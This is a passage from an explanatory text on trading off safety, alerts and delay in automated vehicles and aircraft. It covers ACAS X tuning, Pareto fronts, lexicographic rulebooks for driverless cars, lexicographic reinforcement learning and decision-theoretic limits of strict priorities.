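Here c is the immediate cost, P is the probability that the next state is s′, and the minimum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The calculation starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards one step at a time. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) reports that this took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system looks up the costs every second and picks the action with the lowest cost. If its sensors leave the state uncertain, it averages the costs over the possible states.

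ACAS X minimises a weighted sum of penalties, which determine how many alerts it will issue to prevent one near collision. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a near collision and 0.001 for an alert (made-up values). At the last moment when an alert could help, the system issues one only if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than 0.001.

Preventing collisions conflicts with limiting alerts because the system has to decide whether to alert pilots while most threatening encounters could still end harmlessly. Waiting would show which ones are dangerous but leave the pilots less time to respond. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013), in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System*, report that more than 80% of TCAS alerts in US monitoring data came during normal operations. Lowering the penalty for an alert would prevent more simulated collisions, but pilots who hear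 too many false alarms may stop trusting the system. The alert rate is therefore partly a safety measure, and a simulation in which pilots respond the same way however often they hear an alarm won't capture this effect.

Part of the conflict came from the old rules. When two aircraft are at almost the same altitude, the optimised logic sometimes waits briefly until it is clearer which will end up higher. Waiting avoids some needless alerts and some instructions that would later have to be reversed. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos write that the delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

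### Nine rounds of tuning

Holland and colleagues describe fifteen months of work on the costs. In each of nine rounds, the team computed a new table and tested it on millions of artificial encounters, generated from a model built from nine months of US radar data. They also replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. They compared the results with TCAS and changed the costs. They aimed to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure, in effect seeking a design that dominated it.

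The first table was safer than TCAS but hard to fly with. It reversed its instructions nearly five times as often, including ten times during 21 seconds of alerts in one encounter. The first three versions issued fewer alerts overall but more of the disruptive alerts to climb or descend. The team raised the penalty for a reversal, made the penalty for any second reversal infinite, and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one.

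The final round compared with TCAS as follows. The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

| Measure | ACAS X compared with TCAS |
|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 1.48% against 3.60% |
| All alerts | 50% or 59% fewer (the paper gives both figures) |
| Disruptive climb and descend alerts | 28% fewer |
| Instructions to cross the other aircraft's altitude | 53% fewer |
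| Alerts later strengthened | 6% more |

The last row follows from the design. ACAS X starts with the least disruptive advisory that should be safe and strengthens it if the aircraft keep getting closer, whereas TCAS often starts with a forceful one and relaxes it. Pilots may well prefer the new pattern. But if having fewer strengthened alerts counts as an objective, ACAS X doesn't dominate TCAS, even though it halves the collision risk and the number of alerts.

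### A front that exposed a bad rule

The tuning team compared one design at a time with TCAS. In *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, Lepird (2015) computed a whole Pareto front for one part of ACAS X, the rule for issuing traffic alerts. He tried to minimise both traffic alerts and "surprise" advisories, which are instructions to manoeuvre that come without a traffic alert at least six seconds earlier.

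Testing a complete ACAS X design took about 20 minutes on 512 computing nodes, so testing 5,000 designs would have taken more than two months. If simulated pilots ignore traffic alerts and respond only to advisories, changing the alert rule doesn't change the flights. Lepird could therefore record 100,000 encounters once and test each new alert rule on the recordings.

He searched with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of candidate designs and breeds new ones from the best. It sorts the candidates into layers. The top layer holds those that no other candidate dominates, and each later layer holds those that are undominated once the layers above are removed. When only part of a layer fits in the population, the algorithm keeps the candidates furthest from their neighbours, so that the final set covers the whole front. The search took about 40 minutes.

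ACAS X could not match TCAS on both traffic alerts and surprise advisories. If it issued as few alerts as TCAS, it would produce about three times as many surprise advisories, and if it matched TCAS on surprise advisories, it would issue about twice as many alerts. A week-long brute-force search gave similar results, so the fault was in the rule and no choice of settings would fix it.

The rule for traffic alerts required two conditions: doing nothing had to score badly, and some advisory had to score almost as well as doing nothing. When two aircraft were at nearly the same altitude, the second condition failed. Doing nothing scored badly, but every advisory scored worse because the system was delaying any advisory until it was clearer which aircraft would be higher. It therefore gave no traffic alert, even seconds before issuing an advisory. Lepird changed the rule to require only one of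 the conditions and ran the search again. Some points on the new front beat TCAS on both objectives.

Experts at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) picked one of the new points. In the simulations, it produced 1,056 traffic alerts, compared with 1,224 for TCAS, and both produced 13 surprise advisories. It therefore dominates TCAS on these two objectives under the usual definition, but not under the textbook chapter's stricter one.

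With the Pareto front, Lepird could see that every setting of the faulty rule was poor. A weighted score would probably not have exposed the fault so clearly. It would have returned the best settings for that rule, and a designer who disliked them might have blamed the weights.

### Discards and prices

A front lets a designer discard options without deciding how much each objective matters. In *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories*, Katz and colleagues (2022) tested instructions to speed up or slow down, which engineers had proposed for helicopters and air taxis because they keep the aircraft on its route. The instructions reduced collision risk, but were less safe and less efficient than telling the pilot to turn, climb or descend, so no weighting of those two objectives would favour them. This result applies only to the final minute before a potential collision,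 and Katz and colleagues add that speed changes may be more useful for keeping aircraft apart earlier.

For the remaining options, a front shows how much one objective worsens when another improves. If we ignore option E and property damage and order the shuttle's options from least to most safe, moving from A to B adds 1,111 hours of delay per serious injury avoided, moving from B to C adds 778, and moving from C to D adds 15.8 million, or about 1,800 years. Usually each improvement adds more delay per injury avoided than the one before. The fall from 1,111 to 778 is the dent in the front that prevents a weighted sum from ever selecting B. The jump to 15.8 million is useful to know however one values an injury, because few people would accept that much delay to avoid one.

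### Where a front misleads

A front depends on which objectives the designer included. If the shuttle's designer leaves out delay, D dominates C, with slightly fewer injuries and the same damage. C, waiting behind the cyclist, then drops off the front, even though it was the best choice over an enormous range of prices. Adding an objective can bring a discarded option back, but it can't remove one from the front unless that option exactly ties with another on the existing objectives. Anyone defending a dominated design can therefore look for a measure on which it does better, as a defender of TCAS could with strengthened alerts. Sometimes that measure should be included. Lepird noted that FAA experts would still review his new rule encounter by encounter, because pilots may want some of the alerts it removed.

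A Pareto front is also only as accurate as the estimates used to compute it. The version of ACAS X that Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos tested in 2012 issued 40% fewer alerts than TCAS overall, but 38% more when aircraft approached parallel runways. The model used for the optimisation had left out those approaches. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer also warn that logic optimised for pilots who always respond in the same way can become less safe when real pilots don't.

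Even the baseline system, TCAS, had a risk ratio of 8.96% in the 2012 tests and 3.60% in the 2013 tests, presumably because the encounters or assumptions differed. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS cuts the risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft carries it and about 62 if both do, which correspond to risk ratios of 12.5% and 1.6%. Designs therefore belong on the same front only if engineers tested them under the same conditions. Optimisation also adds bias, because a design is more likely to look undominated if the simulation happens to underestimate its risk. Engineers can reduce this bias by retesting the selected designs on new encounters, and they can find some of the model's errors with real flights. After a nine-month trial across the United States, ACAS X still needed changes to its traffic-alert logic.

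With many objectives, a Pareto front rules out few designs. Lepird notes that the front's size grows exponentially with the number of objectives. Suppose 100 designs have random, unrelated results on each objective. About five of them are on the front with two objectives, and about 98 with twelve, because a design must do at least as well on all twelve to dominate another, and a given design has a 1 in 4,096 chance of doing so. Real objectives are seldom unrelated, and the front is smaller when they tend to improve together. Lepird's team tracked twelve measures when they tuned the main costs of ACAS X, and for that job they went back to a weighted score, with weights based partly on experts' preferences.

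### Picking a point

In the traffic-alert case the front was short and clear, but it didn't determine which design to use. Several designs on it had fewer alerts and fewer surprise advisories than TCAS. The FAA's experts picked one that matched TCAS on surprise advisories and took the whole gain as fewer alerts. Other experts with the same chart could have kept the number of alerts the same as TCAS and taken the gain as fewer surprise advisories.

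The textbook chapter observes that anyone who selects one design from a front has indirectly chosen a single objective. Often the choice only narrows the exchange rate to a range. If we again leave out property damage and option E, an operator who picks C for the shuttle has valued a serious injury at between 926 hours and 15.8 million hours of delay. An operator who picks D has valued it even higher. The shape of the front doesn't make either operator wrong, so choosing between C and D requires a value judgement.

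## How do strict priority orderings work?

In a strict priority ordering, the designer ranks the objectives, and a lower objective counts only when the options tie on all the higher ones. Mathematicians call this ordering lexicographic because dictionaries order words in the same way, letter by letter. The designer needs to judge only which objectives matter more, and so can rank injuries above delay without being able to say how many hours of delay an injury is worth.

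Suppose again that lower is better on every objective, and number the objectives from most to least important. Option x comes ahead of option y if, for some objective k,

fₖ(x) < fₖ(y), and fᵢ(x) = fᵢ(y) for every i < k.

The basic algorithm solves one optimisation problem per objective. It minimises the first objective, adds a constraint that holds it at that minimum, then minimises the second objective among the options that remain, and so on down the list. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) call this the preemptive scheme and note that the amount of computation depends heavily on the number of objectives.

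Injuries, property damage and delay can be ranked in six ways for the shuttle behind the cyclist. The planner chooses option D (stop until the street is empty) under the two rankings that put injuries first, and option A (pass at speed) under the other four. It never chooses B, C or E. With injuries first, D beats C because it causes 0.99 injuries per million encounters instead of 1, and the planner does not consider D's 570 extra seconds of delay. An obvious objection to strict priorities is that they accept such a long delay for so small a reduction in injuries, but the strength of this objection depends on how the designer measures each objective.

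### Rulebooks

Traffic rules can conflict just as objectives do. Aptiv's *Structured AI and Rulebooks* gives the example of a car that has to stop at a green light to avoid a jaywalking pedestrian. Halder and colleagues consider writing an exception for each such case cumbersome and often intractable, because too many combinations of rules can conflict. Minimum-violation planning instead uses a ranking of the rules and a measure of how badly a trajectory breaks each one.

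*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) sets out a general method for writing such rankings, which the driverless-car developer nuTonomy, an Aptiv company, used for its cars. A rule here is a function that scores every outcome, with zero for full compliance and higher scores for worse violations. An outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene. No outcome counts as infeasible, because a car may face only bad outcomes and must still pick the least bad one.

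The car's behavior therefore depends heavily on how a rule measures violations. Suppose the speed limit is 45 km/h. When the car must exceed it, a rule that gives 0 for staying below the limit and 1 for exceeding it doesn't favor a small violation over a large one. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the time above the limit, or multiplying that time by the largest excess. These measures can rank the same violations differently. A car that speeds for two seconds and peaks at 55 km/h does better on time than one that speeds for four seconds and peaks at 48 km/h, but worse on the product (20 against 12). For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that the car still brakes when it can no longer avoid the impact.

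Measuring violations also makes ties common. If a clearance rule requires one metre, every trajectory that keeps at least one metre away scores zero on it, and lower-ranked rules decide among them. The designer has in effect set how much clearance is enough. A strict ranking of such rules is much less extreme than a strict ranking of expected injuries, where exact ties almost never happen.

A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities between some or all of them. Two rules can have a strict priority, have equal rank, or be incomparable, which means that the designer has not ranked them against each other. In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), collision avoidance has strict priority over the correct use of turn signals, while the safety of property appears in an example of incomparable rules. The priorities between rules produce an order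 on outcomes:

Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less.

If the designer ranks all the rules one above another, this definition gives the lexicographic ordering. If the designer ranks none of them, no higher rule can make up for a worse violation, so x must do at least as well as y on every rule, which is the comparison behind the Pareto front. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) adds that weighted sums correspond to a rulebook whose rules all have equal rank. This holds once the designer merges the rules into one score, because equal rank alone doesn't determine how much of one violation offsets another.

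### Lane keeping or clearance

Censi and colleagues work through a car that meets an obstacle in its lane and has four trajectories to choose from.

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Longer than a |
| c | No | Yes | No | Longer than b |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

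The first rulebook ranks avoiding being blocked highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance sit between them, with neither ranked above the other. Trajectories b, c and d all beat a because they get past the obstacle and a does not. Trajectory c beats d because the two differ only in length and c is shorter. But b and c are incomparable, since b violates clearance and c violates lane keeping, so the planner may pick either.

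Ranking lane keeping above clearance gives the order b, c, d, a, so the car squeezes past within its lane. The reverse ranking gives c, d, b, a, and the car crosses the line to keep its distance. Censi and colleagues tested both rankings on the planner for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, with a stationary vehicle in the way. The planned paths differed as the theory predicts, and no weight changed between the two runs. A person who has never seen the planner's code can understand how the rankings differ and decide which is better.

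### Fault above harm

In another of their examples, a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle in its lane. If the opposite lane is empty, the car crosses the double line, because its rulebook ranks avoiding collisions above respecting the line. If a vehicle is coming the other way, the car will hit something whichever lane it takes. Censi and colleagues rank the rule against collisions that would be the car's fault above the rule against collisions that a third party causes, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle.

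They tested this by making two vehicles suddenly appear to the planner about 12 metres ahead, both moving towards the car at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared. The collision rules measured the car's expected speed at impact. When the planner treated all collisions alike, the car swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to brake. With the at-fault rule ranked highest, the car stayed in its lane and collided at a higher speed with the vehicle driving against the traffic.

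The paper doesn't give the two impact speeds, but its other figures allow an estimate. Braking in a straight line, the car would hit the vehicle in its own lane at about 4.1 metres per second. One extra metre of braking distance would lower that to 3.4 and cut the car's kinetic energy by about a third. A small swerve can therefore make a real difference to the harm, but the ranking would give even a much larger difference no weight, because a strict priority ignores how much more the lower-ranked rule is violated.

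One argument for this ranking is that swerving into the opposite lane shifts the harm from someone else's mistake onto a driver who has done nothing wrong. Drivers can also predict a car more easily if it stays in its lane. But an obstacle that is there through someone else's fault could be a child who has run into the road. The two-rule version would treat hitting the child as less serious than any at-fault collision, even a slow scrape with an empty car.

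Censi and colleagues had already described a rule that would prevent this, based on the energy transferred to human bodies. If a designer ranked it above both collision rules, fault would matter only when choosing between outcomes equally harmful to people. Their example hierarchy for an autonomous taxi puts human safety first, so the two-rule version is probably meant as a demonstration. However, they also write that the two-rule version fully captures the responsibility-based safety model of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, which suggests they consider ranking by fault a serious option.

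### Completing a partial ranking

A partial ranking lets different people write different parts of a specification. Censi and colleagues imagine a base rulebook that many countries share, which local authorities and then manufacturers complete. They allow three operations:

- **Priority refinement** adds a priority between two rules, as in the choice between lane keeping and clearance.
- **Aggregation** merges rules of equal rank into one, for example by adding them with positive weights.
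- **Augmentation** adds a new rule below all the existing ones.

Each operation provably preserves every strict preference between outcomes that the rulebook already implied, so a manufacturer can settle questions the regulator left open without reversing the regulator's decisions.

However, the guarantee makes omissions hard to correct. If the shared rulebook has no rule about clearance from cyclists, a manufacturer can add one only at the bottom, below comfort. Placing it higher could reverse a preference that the regulator had fixed, so the regulator would have to revise the rulebook to do that.

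Aggregation also brings exchange rates back. In one nuTonomy experiment, a stationary vehicle kept the car from changing lanes at the proper distance before an intersection. Censi and colleagues gave equal rank to the rules against changing lanes too close to the intersection and against turning sharply, and added them with a constant in front of the turning rule. Changing the constant changed the planned path, so a reader would need the constant as well as the ranking to know what the car will do.

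nuTonomy's own rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, in about a dozen ranked groups. They considered every priority open for discussion except human safety at the top.

### Relaxing the lowest rules first

*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) presents a controller that generates trajectories from a rulebook, which by itself only ranks outcomes. The controller requires a ranking in which any two rules either have equal rank or a clear priority. It turns each rule into a limit on steering and acceleration that keeps the car from violating the rule, and first looks for a trajectory that satisfies all of them. If there is none, it relaxes classes of equally ranked rules, starting with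 the lowest. With three classes, it tries relaxing class 1 (the lowest), then class 2, then both together, before relaxing class 3. The number of combinations doubles with every class, so the dozen groups that Censi and colleagues had in mind would give 4,096.

Xiao and colleagues simulated three scenes with eight rules. Clearance from pedestrians ranked highest, and lane keeping and comfort ranked just above the minimum speed limit, which was lowest. In a scene with a moving car, a parked car and a pedestrian, no trajectory satisfied every rule, because the required clearances grow with speed. The controller relaxed the minimum speed limit and found a trajectory that violated only that rule, with a violation score of 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1.

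In another scene, a pedestrian had just got out of a parked car. The controller again relaxed only the minimum speed, and this time it stopped the vehicle behind the parked car. Under the paper's definition, a better trajectory would have to keep closer to the minimum speed while still obeying every other rule. But Xiao and colleagues wrote that stopping might not be desirable, so they relaxed lane keeping and comfort as well. The vehicle then drove round the parked car, with scores of 0.06 for lane keeping and 0.36 for minimum speed. Lane keeping outranks minimum speed, so this trajectory is worse than stopping under their own ranking.

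They were evidently willing to accept a small lane violation for a large gain in progress, a trade-off that a strict ranking cannot express. Swapping the two rules would fix this scene, but then the car would leave its lane for even a slight gain in progress whenever it was below the minimum speed. A more careful lane rule might work better, such as one that scores zero when a car briefly crosses the boundary to pass a stationary vehicle.

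The controller isn't strictly lexicographic throughout. When it relaxes several rules at once, it minimises a weighted sum of the relaxations, with larger weights for higher rules. It also compares trajectories only by the highest class of rules that each one violates, so lower classes don't break ties.

### Ranking what the car might hit

Researchers have also applied strict priorities to obstacles. *Prioritized Obstacle Avoidance in Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rasekhipour's thesis at the University of Waterloo, uses model predictive control, in which the controller repeatedly replans a short stretch ahead. The controller separates obstacles that the car can drive over from those it must not cross, and ranks the latter by how serious a crash with them would be. If it cannot avoid all of them, it drops the constraints against the least serious crashes first.

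To run fast enough, the controller approximates the free space around obstacles with straight boundaries, so it misses some trajectories that would have worked. Under a strict ranking, it may therefore give up on avoiding a low-ranked obstacle even when a path around every obstacle exists. Rasekhipour reduced the problem by repeating the approximation. He evaluated the controller in a detailed simulation and ran it on a real test vehicle, which showed that it could work in real time.

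In 2020, Wang and colleagues used lexicographic predictive control to prioritize people's safety. According to Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, the framework ranks road users and chooses trajectories that reduce collision risk for the highest-ranked group first, then for each group below it in turn. Li and Okhrin say that such control methods can offer verifiable safety guarantees but often need careful tuning and rely on policies fixed in advance. The most consequential policy here is the order of the road users. If pedestrians come before passengers, the car must accept any increase in its passengers' risk, however large, to reduce a pedestrian's risk even slightly. Collision risk rarely reaches exactly zero, so this priority rarely stops applying, unlike Xiao and colleagues' clearance rules, which are satisfied once the car is far enough away.

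### Fitting a ranking into one score

Solving one problem per objective takes time that a moving car may not have, so several groups have tried to turn the ranking into a single score. Vamplew and colleagues' point that no single number can represent a strict ordering holds for continuous measurements, but not once the designer rounds them. Suppose three objectives each have ten levels, from 0 to 9. Then

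J = 100·v₁ + 10·v₂ + v₃

sorts the options exactly as a strict ranking would. One step on the first objective is worth 100, and the other two together can never differ by more than 99. This is a weighted sum, but its weights come from the number of levels and don't require a judgement about what an injury is worth. Halder and colleagues do the same with binary digits, with finer levels in some ranges than in others. A standard solver can then handle the whole ranking in one optimisation.

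The designer's choice of rounding determines how small a difference in injuries is too small to count. If the shuttle's designer rounds injuries per million encounters to whole numbers, C and D tie at 1. They also tie on property damage, so the shuttle chooses the option with less delay and waits behind the cyclist. If the designer rounds to hundredths, C and D no longer tie on injuries, and the shuttle stops for ten minutes.

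*Optimization of Rulebooks via Asymptotically Representing Lexicographic Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) avoids rounding by using a function that approaches the strict ranking as the algorithm runs. In its worked examples, both of its algorithms found decisions that satisfied as many of the important rules as possible, including where other methods failed.

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, gave up strict priorities to make their controller faster. They work at Torc Robotics, a driverless-truck company that Daimler Truck owns, and describe the controller as a research prototype. It sorts nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. Each tier has a slack, the amount by which the controller may violate that tier's rules. The controller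 minimises a weighted sum of the squared slacks, with weights that differ by orders of magnitude. Strict priorities would require it to solve several hard problems in each of its ten cycles a second. Solving one such problem took a median of 28 milliseconds and at most 104.

They call the result a priority bias. The controller allows small violations of the top tier mainly because the penalty squares the slack. With made-up weights of 10,000 for safety and 10 for comfort, a safety slack of 0.01 adds a penalty of 1 and a comfort slack of 0.5 adds 2.5, so the controller would accept the safety violation to avoid the discomfort. A penalty proportional to the slack can enforce a rule exactly if its weight is large enough, but Hajieghrary and colleagues found the squared version more reliable to solve.

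They tested it on 150 recorded scenes from Waymo's public data. Averaged over sixteen safety and regulatory rules, its compliance was 0.04 percentage points below that of a replay of the human driver's recorded trajectory. Some losses were larger, mostly in the hardest scenes. Compliance fell by 2.3 points for the speed limit and by 2.9 points for the rule against driving on surfaces unfit for vehicles.

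### Strict priorities in learned policies

Reinforcement learning needs a different method because the best achievable result on each objective isn't known at the start. Skalse and colleagues define a lexicographically optimal policy as one that has the highest expected total on the first reward and, among the policies that achieve this, the highest on the second, and so on. For each reward, their simplest algorithm learns to estimate how well each action will turn out. In each state, it keeps the actions within a small tolerance of the best on the first reward, then narrows these down by the second. They prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, it keeps trying every action in every state, and the tolerance is smaller than any real difference between two actions.

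A designer usually can't check beforehand whether the tolerance meets this condition. If the tolerance is too large, the loss on the first reward can reach the tolerance divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the factor by which the software discounts rewards for each step into the future. If γ is 0.99, a tolerance of 0.01 per decision can add up to a loss of 1, so small losses at each step may become a large one over a whole trip.

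They compared three versions of their method with methods that maximise reward under a cap on cost, running each ten times in three simulated tasks:

- **Balancing a pole on a cart**, with a cost for leaving a safe area. All three lexicographic versions learned fairly safe behaviour. Two of them pushed the cost down harder than the rest and earned less reward.
- **Crossing a grid with unsafe squares**, where random pushes sometimes moved the agent. The lexicographic version with separate estimates for each reward was the safest of all the methods, but it earned no reward at all. The other two were about as safe as most of the capped methods and earned the most reward.
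- **Driving through a busy intersection**, with a reward for arriving and a cost for each collision. Every method collided about as often as an agent that acted at random, although the methods still learned to arrive more often.

Skalse and colleagues call the intersection result "graceful failure" because the software went on to improve the lower objective when it couldn't improve the higher one. That description is reasonable for a research algorithm, but in a real car the result would mean that the software had learned to reach its destination without learning to avoid crashes. A strict ordering ranks the policies that the software can find and doesn't ensure that any of them is safe. These algorithms also don't guarantee safety during training. Their advantage over a cap is that the designer can ask for the safest possible policy without knowing how safe that is.

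A second family of Skalse and colleagues' algorithms adjusts a policy directly under constraints. In *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023) criticised this family for trading higher-priority objectives off against lower ones during training. Their own method learns the most important task first and records which actions are close enough to the best for that task. It then learns the next task using only those actions. In simulated robot control, it followed the priorities while it was still learning, unlike the methods they compared it with.

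### Reading and auditing a ranking

The main attraction of a strict ranking is that people can discuss it without choosing numerical weights. A regulator, a cyclist or a judge can dispute the rule "clearance comes before lane keeping". The planner can also compare options without a common unit, so it never has to convert metres of clearance into seconds of delay. Squaring the measure for one rule in a full ranking leaves the order of outcomes unchanged, whereas in a weighted sum it would change the exchange rates between rules.

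That independence from scale weakens when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one trajectory will exceed the speed limit by 10 km/h, while another has an even chance of exceeding it by 16 km/h or not at all. The second has the lower average excess (8 against 10) but the higher average squared excess (128 against 100). So the choice of a planner that compares averages can depend on how each violation is measured, even under a strict ranking. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* and *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* both extend the method to uncertain outcomes, which real planners always face.

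A ranking is also easy to adapt. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, sorts its rules into groups so that users can reorder whole groups at once. An ambulance on duty, for example, may put progress above the rules of the road and drive against traffic. The paper also proposes learning the order from examples. The algorithm starts with a default ranking, compares it with people's preferences between trajectories, and keeps swapping groups to improve the match. The resulting ranking is still readable, but the reasons for its order are now the preferences of the people who labelled the examples.

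In a position paper for a 2026 IEEE IV workshop, Goossens, van der Ploeg and colleagues argue that rulebooks make the evaluation of driving consistent and transparent. Xiao and colleagues built an audit of this kind, which fails a trajectory if their controller can find a better one. One hand-drawn trajectory came slightly too close to a pedestrian (a violation score of 0.01), left its lane (0.23) and crowded a moving vehicle (0.22). It failed because the controller found an alternative that violated only lane keeping (0.12) and minimum speed (0.11). An engineer can repeat the test and see which rule decided the result. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the audit would also fail a trajectory that was only very slightly worse than the best available, and they suggest adding a provisional pass.

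Hajieghrary and colleagues' controller records how far it relaxed each rule in every cycle, so an engineer investigating an incident can see which rules it relaxed beforehand. A safety regulator can also inspect the tiers and object to a rule's placement before the vehicle is on the road. For example, the rule on distance to the vehicle ahead is in the efficiency tier, below comfort. Collision avoidance is in the safety tier, which may be enough protection, but a regulator might well want following distance ranked higher.

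## Where do strict priorities break down, and do thresholds repair them?

When avoiding injuries ranks first, the shuttle behind the cyclist stops until the street is empty (option D) instead of waiting behind the cyclist (option C). Over a million encounters, this avoids 0.01 serious injuries and adds 570 million seconds of delay, or about 158,000 hours. D would still rank above C if it avoided only one injury in a trillion encounters, or if it delayed the passengers by a day each time.

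The same problem would arise with real figures in place of the made-up table. Expected injuries almost never tie exactly, so if a ranking starts with them, they will in practice decide the result alone, even when the difference is too small for any operator to check. In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) calls this the low risk problem, in which a negligible chance of violating the higher consideration outweighs any amount of the lower one.

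### What a strict priority gives up

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows a single number for each outcome if someone's preferences meet four conditions. A strict priority breaks only one of them, continuity. Take three outcomes, with p better than q and q better than r. Continuity requires that for some probability α,

α·p + (1 − α)·r ≈ q

The left side is a gamble that gives p with probability α and r otherwise, and ≈ means "equally good". Let p be arriving on time, q arriving thirty seconds late, and r seriously injuring the cyclist. Someone who would accept a one-in-a-billion chance of r to arrive on time, but not a one-in-ten chance, has a balance point somewhere in between. A strict priority has no balance point, because the gamble is better than q when α is exactly 1 and worse at every lower value.

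In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved a theorem about preferences that need not satisfy continuity. As Shakerinava and colleagues state it, the other three conditions are completeness (the person can rank any two gambles), transitivity (the rankings contain no cycles) and independence (putting the same coin toss before both gambles doesn't change their order). Preferences meet these three conditions exactly when each outcome can be given a list of numbers that ranks gambles in the following way. Each number is averaged over a gamble's possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and two gambles are ranked by the first average in the list that differs. If continuity also holds, the list needs only one number.

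This leaves very few options between an exchange rate and a strict priority. A designer may find D absurd and still refuse to say what risk of injury is worth accepting to save thirty seconds. By Hausner's theorem, that designer has to give up completeness, transitivity or independence. Leaving two rules unranked in a rulebook gives up completeness. Most other repairs give up transitivity or independence.

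The theorem doesn't fix the length of the list, and Shakerinava and colleagues wanted a condition that does. Their "Safety First" axiom supposes an outcome o† so bad that any chance of it spoils a gamble:

ε·o† + (1 − ε)·p ≺ q for all safe gambles p and q and every ε > 0

Here ≺ means "worse than". With this axiom, and continuity among the safe gambles, two numbers are enough to rank gambles. The first depends only on the probability of staying safe. The second is the expected reward, which matters only when the first is tied. In the paper's illustration, an agent plans four moves ahead on a small map. From one square, it passes up a high reward because the other direction is safer. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes for the reward.

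The axiom has only one level of disaster, so a crash that breaks a leg and a crash that kills ten people would count the same if both were "unsafe". Shakerinava and colleagues write that such objectives suit only settings where the goals "cannot be traded off", and that such settings may be uncommon in practice. In another of their examples, a path to a target can cut through a danger zone or go around it. The strict ordering takes the detour, which leaves no risk to reduce. But all five of the shuttle's options carry some risk, and whenever passengers get in, they accept some risk in order to arrive.

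### A scanner against a one-in-a-billion risk

A strict priority of life over property is easy to accept when the harm is certain, as when a driverless lorry must hit either a person or a wall. It is harder to accept when the risk to life is tiny. Suppose the lorry is carrying a $2 million medical scanner. Braking hard will certainly wreck the scanner, while braking gently will save it but add a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone. The strict priority requires braking hard, even though the added risk is worth only about 1.4 cents at the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million for a statistical life.

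Under the same official figure, the lorry would save the scanner until the chance of a death reached 14%. Many people would give up the scanner at a much lower risk, because they value life more highly relative to property than the official figure implies. But unless they would also wreck it to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of death, they are still trading property against risk to life at some rate, which the rule "life before property" doesn't express.

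An infinite penalty for injuring anyone is no better, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity. All five of the shuttle's options would have the same infinite expected penalty, so the planner could pick any of them. Lee-Stronach calls this the permissiveness problem and avoids it with a list like Hausner's, whose finite numbers the decision-maker compares in order. This list distinguishes large risks from small ones, but it again requires a choice of D.

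### Capping injuries

The most obvious repair is a threshold. The designer picks a level of injuries that counts as good enough, and the system chooses among options that meet it by lower-priority objectives. For the shuttle, suppose property damage comes next and then delay.

| Cap on serious injuries per million encounters | Options that meet it | Choice | Deciding objective |
|---|---|---|---|
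| 7 | B, C, D, E | B (pass slowly) | Property damage |
| 5 | C, D, E | C (wait behind) | Delay, because C and D tie on property |
| 0.995 | D | D (stop until the street is empty) | Injuries |

The ranking is the same in all three rows, so the shuttle's choices differ because of the cap. The operator could truthfully claim to put safety first in each case, but that claim doesn't explain how the shuttle drives. The order of the lower objectives also matters. With a cap of 5 and delay ranked above property, the shuttle chooses E and hits the parked cars.

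The cap need not be exact, though. With property second, any cap from 1 up to just below 6 gives C, so people who disagree about the right figure may still agree about what the shuttle should do.

A cap causes problems on both sides of the threshold. Once an option meets the cap, further safety has no effect on the choice. With a cap of 7, an option with one injury and $80,001 of damage per million encounters would lose to B, which has six injuries and $80,000 of damage. Just above the cap, the strict priority applies in full again. With a cap of 0.995, C misses by 0.005 injuries, so the passengers again wait ten minutes.

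### Risk budgets

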